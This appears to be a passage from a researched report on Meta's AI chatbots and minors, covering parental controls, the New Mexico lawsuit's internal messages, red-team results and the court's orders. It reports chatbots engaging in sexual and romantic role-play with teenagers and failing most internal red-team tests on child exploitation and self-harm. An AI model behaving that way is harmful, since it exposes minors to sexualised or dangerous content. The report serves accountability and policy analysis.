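Training makes a chatbot less likely to give a forbidden reply, but does not rule it out. Meta's announcement also covered only teenagers, and did not address romantic role-play with adults or chatbots that claim to be real.

In October 2025, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang announced parental controls for the following year in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*. Parents would be able to switch off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the topics their children discussed. Fortune noted that they would not be able to switch off the Meta AI assistant or read full conversations. Leaving the assistant on was a considerable gap, because in the Journal's tests it had engaged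 in sexual role-play just as the characters had.

That same week Meta said it would model its chatbots' replies to teenagers on film ratings for ages 13 and up. The comparison is awkward because a film suitable for a 13-year-old may contain a love story, and watching one is different from having a chatbot play the lover. Meta's separate rule against romantic conversations with teenagers still applies. Under an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, Meta later added a note that the association had not worked on the settings and does not endorse them.

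### The suspension of AI characters

On January 23, 2026, Meta announced in an update to the October post that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide over the following weeks. The company said it was building a better version of the characters, to which the promised parental controls would apply. Oreskovic (2026) pointed out that the announcement came days before the New Mexico trial. The approaching trial may have prompted the suspension, but Meta's statement isn't enough to establish whether it did.

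The suspension covered everyone who had given a teenager's birthdate and anyone who claimed to be an adult but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as a teenager. In principle, it was the most effective of the changes, because it blocked teenagers' access to the characters instead of relying on how well Meta had trained them. Teenagers could still use the assistant, and adults' access didn't change.

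Teenagers had apparently not regained access to the characters by late 2026. Meta revised the announcement again in April to add the note about film ratings and gave no date for the characters' return.

### Alerts, supervision and age detection

With the characters gone, Meta concentrated on letting parents supervise the assistant. Since April 2026, parents who have turned on supervision have been able to see the topics their teenager raised with Meta AI over the past seven days, even when the assistant refused to answer. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) gives examples of the topic labels, such as "School," "Lifestyle" and "Health and Wellbeing," and of subcategories such as fitness and mental health, but does not include romance among them. A parent could learn that a child had asked about mental health but not how the chatbot had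 replied, even though the 2025 controversy was over the chatbot's replies.

In July, Meta introduced more specific alerts, for conversations in which a teenager may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. An AI system looks for these conversations, and a person reviews each one before Meta contacts the parents. *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), published by Meta, says the company will alert parents when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, accepting some false alarms. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, only for parents using Instagram's supervision tools, and Meta promised to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. The company was then still building a way to notify emergency services. It also let parents choose a stricter setting that makes the assistant decline more requests.

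In October Meta extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app, which the April tool had not covered. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that parents there can also see topics but not conversations, and can choose the stricter setting.

Josh Golin, who runs the child-advocacy group Fairplay, had already objected to this approach in February, when Instagram began alerting parents to searches about self-harm. He told Fortune that Meta was "shifting the burden to parents" and that children deserve protection whether or not their parents enroll. His objection is stronger for chatbots than for searches because Meta controls the chatbots' replies. Meta says the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but its announcement did not give the number. Children with inattentive parents are the least likely to be enrolled, and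 they may need the protection most. Still, a parent who gets an alert about suicide can act on it, and the rules on romance apply by default, even if no parent enrolls.

In November Meta also began extending its age-detection system worldwide, moving users it judges to be 13 to 17 into teen accounts even if they signed up as adults, according to MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026).

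Meta's announcements give no error rate for the age detection and no figure for how often the retrained assistant still breaks the rule on romance. For the July changes, more than 75 mental health clinicians reviewed replies to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm, but Meta didn't say how many replies they found unsuitable. Outside testing of Meta's older safeguards gives some reason to want those numbers. In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and several child-safety groups reported on 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They judged 30 ineffective or discontinued, nine effective with limitations, and eight fully effective. Meta said the report misrepresented its work. The report preceded most of the chatbot changes and can't show whether they work. Repeating the Journal's tests would be more informative. Testers could register some accounts with a minor's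 birthdate and others as adults, then mention being 14 on the adult accounts.

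## The New Mexico case: internal records and the court's order

Some of the records senators had requested from Meta came out through a lawsuit that was not originally about chatbots. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta on December 5, 2023. He accused the company of letting adults use its platforms to obtain sexual images from children, and of hosting a market in child sexual abuse material. His investigators had set up decoy accounts posing as children aged 14 and younger. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*, these accounts received sexually explicit images and posts even when the investigators had shown no interest in them. Meta argued at trial that it had disclosed the risks and "did not deceive anyone."

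Chatbots became part of the case during discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents. Torrez's office obtained employees' emails and messages about AI companions and cited them in a filing that became public on January 26, 2026, a week before the trial. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters story by Jeff Horwitz republished by DZRH News, describes these records. Torrez alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg," had overruled its safety staff and refused to adopt reasonable guardrails.

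Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages or memos that the filing cites. Everything in them about what he thought or had decided comes from employees.

### The messages from early 2024

The earliest objection, from January 2024, was to romantic companions that play a minor for an adult user. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create and market "U18 romantic AI's for adults," using Meta's shorthand for under 18. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block adults from creating such companions because "it sexualizes minors."

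Zuckerberg apparently agreed with them on this. In a February message, an employee whose name is redacted relayed Zuckerberg's view that adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance. The employee also wrote that Zuckerberg wanted sexually "explicit" conversations blocked for at least younger teenagers.

According to a meeting summary dated February 20, 2024, Zuckerberg wanted looser rules elsewhere. He wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed," to frame its approach around "general principles of choice and non-censorship," and to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex." Reuters did not describe the proposal, so it is hard to tell how much he changed the policy.

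In March, two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off," meaning Meta's generative AI features, and that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a "Mark decision." According to the exchange, staff were also working on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18.

The most senior objector was Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who ran Meta's global policy until early 2025. In an email that Reuters quoted without giving its date, Clegg worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked, and said a public backlash would inevitably follow. Reuters did not report whether Zuckerberg saw the email.

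### Explicit talk, romance and parental controls

These messages are evidence about three separate decisions, some of which reflect better on Zuckerberg than others. People arguing about the messages tend to treat them as evidence on a single question, whether he let chatbots have sexual conversations with children.

The messages mostly support Zuckerberg on the issue of explicit talk with minors. Meta spokesman Andy Stone centered his rebuttal on this point, accusing Torrez of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture." He said even the selected documents clearly show Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 AIs for romantic purposes. Both points match the February message. However, the phrase "at least younger teens" leaves it unclear whether the restriction on explicit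 AIs covered 16- and 17-year-olds, and Stone's "younger users" doesn't clarify this.

More than a year later, the Journal's testers found both of the things that Stone said Zuckerberg had ruled out. If Stone's account is accurate, Meta had not carried out Zuckerberg's instructions.

Zuckerberg's position on romantic conversations is less clear. The March exchange describes romance chatbots for under-18s as work in progress, which fits the manual Reuters later obtained. If he objected only to "explicit" conversations, that would have left room for the manual's rule allowing romantic talk with children. But none of the messages Reuters quoted shows him approving romance with minors. Reuters did report that he approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, but that decision was about who could use the product and only indirectly about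 what it could say. Stone's rebuttal does not address romantic but non-explicit conversations between chatbots and teenagers.

The refusal of parental controls is the decision most directly attributed to Zuckerberg, but the evidence is thin. One employee was telling another what the AI group's leaders had said about a decision by Zuckerberg, and managers sometimes invoke the boss to end an argument. Still, Meta has had good reason to deny the claim and does not seem to have done so. Its statement in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* says that parents had "long been able to see" whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, and that Meta had since promised more. Seeing that a child uses a chatbot gives a parent much less control than being able to switch it off, an option Meta did not announce until 19 months after the employees'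 exchange.

### Meta's own tests

The trial also brought out results from Meta's red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system break its rules. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University who testified for the state in February 2026, discussed an internal report dated June 6, 2025. It gave failure rates for three categories of conversation:

| Category | Share of tests failed |
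|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

McCoy's university, NYU Tandon, summarized this in *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* as Meta's chatbots violating the company's content policies up to 67 percent of the time. That wording suggests that the chatbots were in use. Meta replied that the tests had found these problems, so it never released the product, and that the purpose of testing is to find such problems. Axios called the product unreleased in its headline, *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026).

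If Meta held the product back after finding a two-thirds failure rate, as it says, the tests are partly to its credit, because that is what its critics ask companies to do. In that case, though, the tests can't show what teenagers encountered in the chatbots they were using. Those chatbots may have shared some of the weaknesses, since companies often build several products on the same model and filters, but it is unclear whether Meta did so here.

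The red-team figures also don't contradict Meta's claim that 0.02 percent of its chatbots' responses to minors were sexual, because red-teamers write hostile prompts and most teenagers don't. The red-team rate better indicates how the chatbots respond to a teenager who tests their limits or an adult who sets out to misuse them.

It is also unclear what the testers counted as a failure. In June 2025 the Content Risk Standards still allowed romantic conversation with children. If the testers graded against those standards, a romantic conversation with a 14-year-old would have passed as long as the chatbot did not describe a sexual act.

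### The verdict and the fund

The court tried the case in two parts. From February 2 to March 24, 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about risks on its platforms. The jurors found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The number of violations was meant to reflect how many New Mexicans under 18 had used the platforms without being properly informed. That number does not show how much weight, if any, the jurors gave to chatbots.

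Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second part himself in May. He had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public, and if so, what the company should do to end it. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid used the comparison against Meta in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on August 6, where he treated psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

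Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treating young people and most of the rest is for screening. The state had proposed a 15-year program. He cut it to five years and reduced the amount because other social media companies share responsibility. Including the jury's penalty, Meta owes $942 million.

Very little of the court's order is about chatbots. The nuisance findings rest on recommendation algorithms that connect adults with children, features that keep teenagers scrolling, and the burden on schools, hospitals and the police. None of the fund is set aside for harm from AI companions.

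The $942 million is also separate from the $25 billion that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay in October. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) covers that penalty, which came from a case about Meta's public statements on data privacy. They included statements made after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of Facebook users' data. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that the jury counted 26 willful lies.

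### What the judge ordered on chatbots

The 67-page decision discusses chatbots in four paragraphs. In paragraph 33, a finding of fact, Biedscheid wrote that the harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extends to people using its chatbots "in a sexualized way." He relied on Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who had testified that both adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots to create sexualized interactions, and that this is dangerous for minors. The finding includes no estimate of how many children in New Mexico were affected. Biedscheid cited McCoy on addictive design but not on the red-team results. He cited none of the 2024 messages, and the judgment does not mention Zuckerberg by name.

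Biedscheid gives his reasoning in paragraphs 157 and 158. Meta had spent much of both trials explaining that teenagers work hard to get around its age checks and safety tools. Yet the company, he wrote, "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as instructed. He didn't accept that Meta could hold both positions, because teenagers who predictably evade one safeguard will predictably test another. He concluded that malicious or mischievous use of the chatbots was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected."

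Biedscheid's reasoning refutes Meta's complaint that the Journal's testing was too manufactured to matter, because a company can plan for misuse without showing that it is typical. But his reasoning is more lenient toward Meta than the published evidence supports. He wrote about users who misuse a chatbot, while a 13-year-old who flirted with one in early 2025 and got a flirtatious answer was using it within the company's own rules.

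Paragraph 159 requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also keep adults in the state from using a chatbot in a way that "simulates or discusses" a romantic or sexualized interaction with someone under 18. The first requirement forbids what the manual permitted, with no exception for nonsexual romance. The second covers the companions that Sinha and Davis had objected to in January 2024.

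"Prevent" is a demanding standard for a language model, because under a literal reading one bad conversation would put Meta in breach. The surest way to comply is to keep minors from using the chatbots at all, which Meta had already done with its AI characters but not with its assistant.

The word "discusses" causes a different problem. It covers an adult describing abuse they suffered as a child, or a mother asking what to do about a man who has been messaging her daughter. Biedscheid almost certainly did not mean to stop those conversations, but a filter built to satisfy his wording might block them.

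The judge was much more cautious with the rest of Meta's products. He refused to restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or the recommendation algorithms, partly because competitors use them too and partly because they determine how users see other people's posts. Restricting them could conflict with the First Amendment or with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users publish. He did not analyze chatbots this way, although competitors offer those too. Perhaps he thought it unnecessary because a chatbot's replies come from Meta's own system. User-made characters complicate that reasoning, since a user writes the persona and Meta's model generates the replies. Meta could raise the point on appeal.

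### Where the order stops

The order protects only people in New Mexico, so Meta would have to work out which users are there. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) quotes Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, as saying that checking a user's internet address "works reasonably well enough." It also reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures.

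The exclusion of WhatsApp may matter more. Biedscheid found that WhatsApp did not contribute to the nuisance because it doesn't recommend strangers or content to teenagers, and he wrote that his abatement orders apply to Facebook and Instagram and not to WhatsApp. That reasoning fits predators who find children through recommendations better than it fits a chatbot, which teenagers can find without them. New Mexico teenagers who talk to Meta AI on WhatsApp, where most people use it, therefore seem to fall outside the order, even though paragraph 159 refers to Meta's chatbots without naming an app. It is unclear whether the order covers the separate Meta AI app, because the judgment does not discuss it.

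The court's order also leaves some of the problems from 2025 unaddressed. Chatbots may still engage in romantic role-play with adults if no one in the scenario is a minor, and the chatbot orders don't prohibit them from claiming to be human. The judge also did not require Meta to let parents turn the chatbots off.

The state had asked for a child safety monitor, an outside official who would check compliance. Biedscheid refused to appoint one because the state's account of what the monitor would measure, and against what standard, was too vague. Instead, Meta must report its own progress to the court every June 30 and December 31 for five years. If Meta falls short, the state can ask for penalties. The judge can still appoint a monitor later if a particular requirement keeps causing disputes.

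Self-reporting works best when a company must report a number. For detecting new child sexual abuse material, Biedscheid required a baseline and an improvement of at least 5 percent by the end of the period. He set no measure for chatbots, so Meta could report that it has prohibited romantic conversations without saying how often its safeguards fail. Its red-team report shows that it can measure such failures.

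Meta said it would appeal. According to Newsday's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), the company can ask to postpone payment until the appeal is heard, and would owe interest if it lost. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. By early December 2026, no appeals court appeared to have ruled, and the first compliance report was not yet due.

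### The settlement with other states

Twenty days after the New Mexico judgment, Meta settled with most of the other states, which had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep children hooked and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta (2026) counted 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, and put the cost at about $18 billion over ten years. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, gives a lower maximum and counts 51. The difference seems to be Texas, which made a separate agreement, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). New Mexico is not on Meta's list of participants.

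The settlement does not appear to cover chatbots. Neither Meta nor California lists any term on AI characters, the assistant or romantic conversations. The settlement gives teenagers a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., muted notifications during school and hidden like counts. The deal still needed a court's approval when they announced it.

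Meta's agreement with the states could help indirectly. It requires Meta to get better at spotting teenagers who have registered as adults, which would bring more of them under the chatbots' rules for minors. The states also obtained an independent auditor, which Biedscheid had denied New Mexico, to test Meta's compliance every year for five years. But the auditor will check time limits and night blocks, and would have no obvious reason to examine what the chatbots say to teenagers.

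Some of the officials who signed the settlement think chatbots still need to be addressed. "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern," Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the settlement. In *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, Whitford and Miller (2026) expect the states to put growing pressure on chatbot makers.
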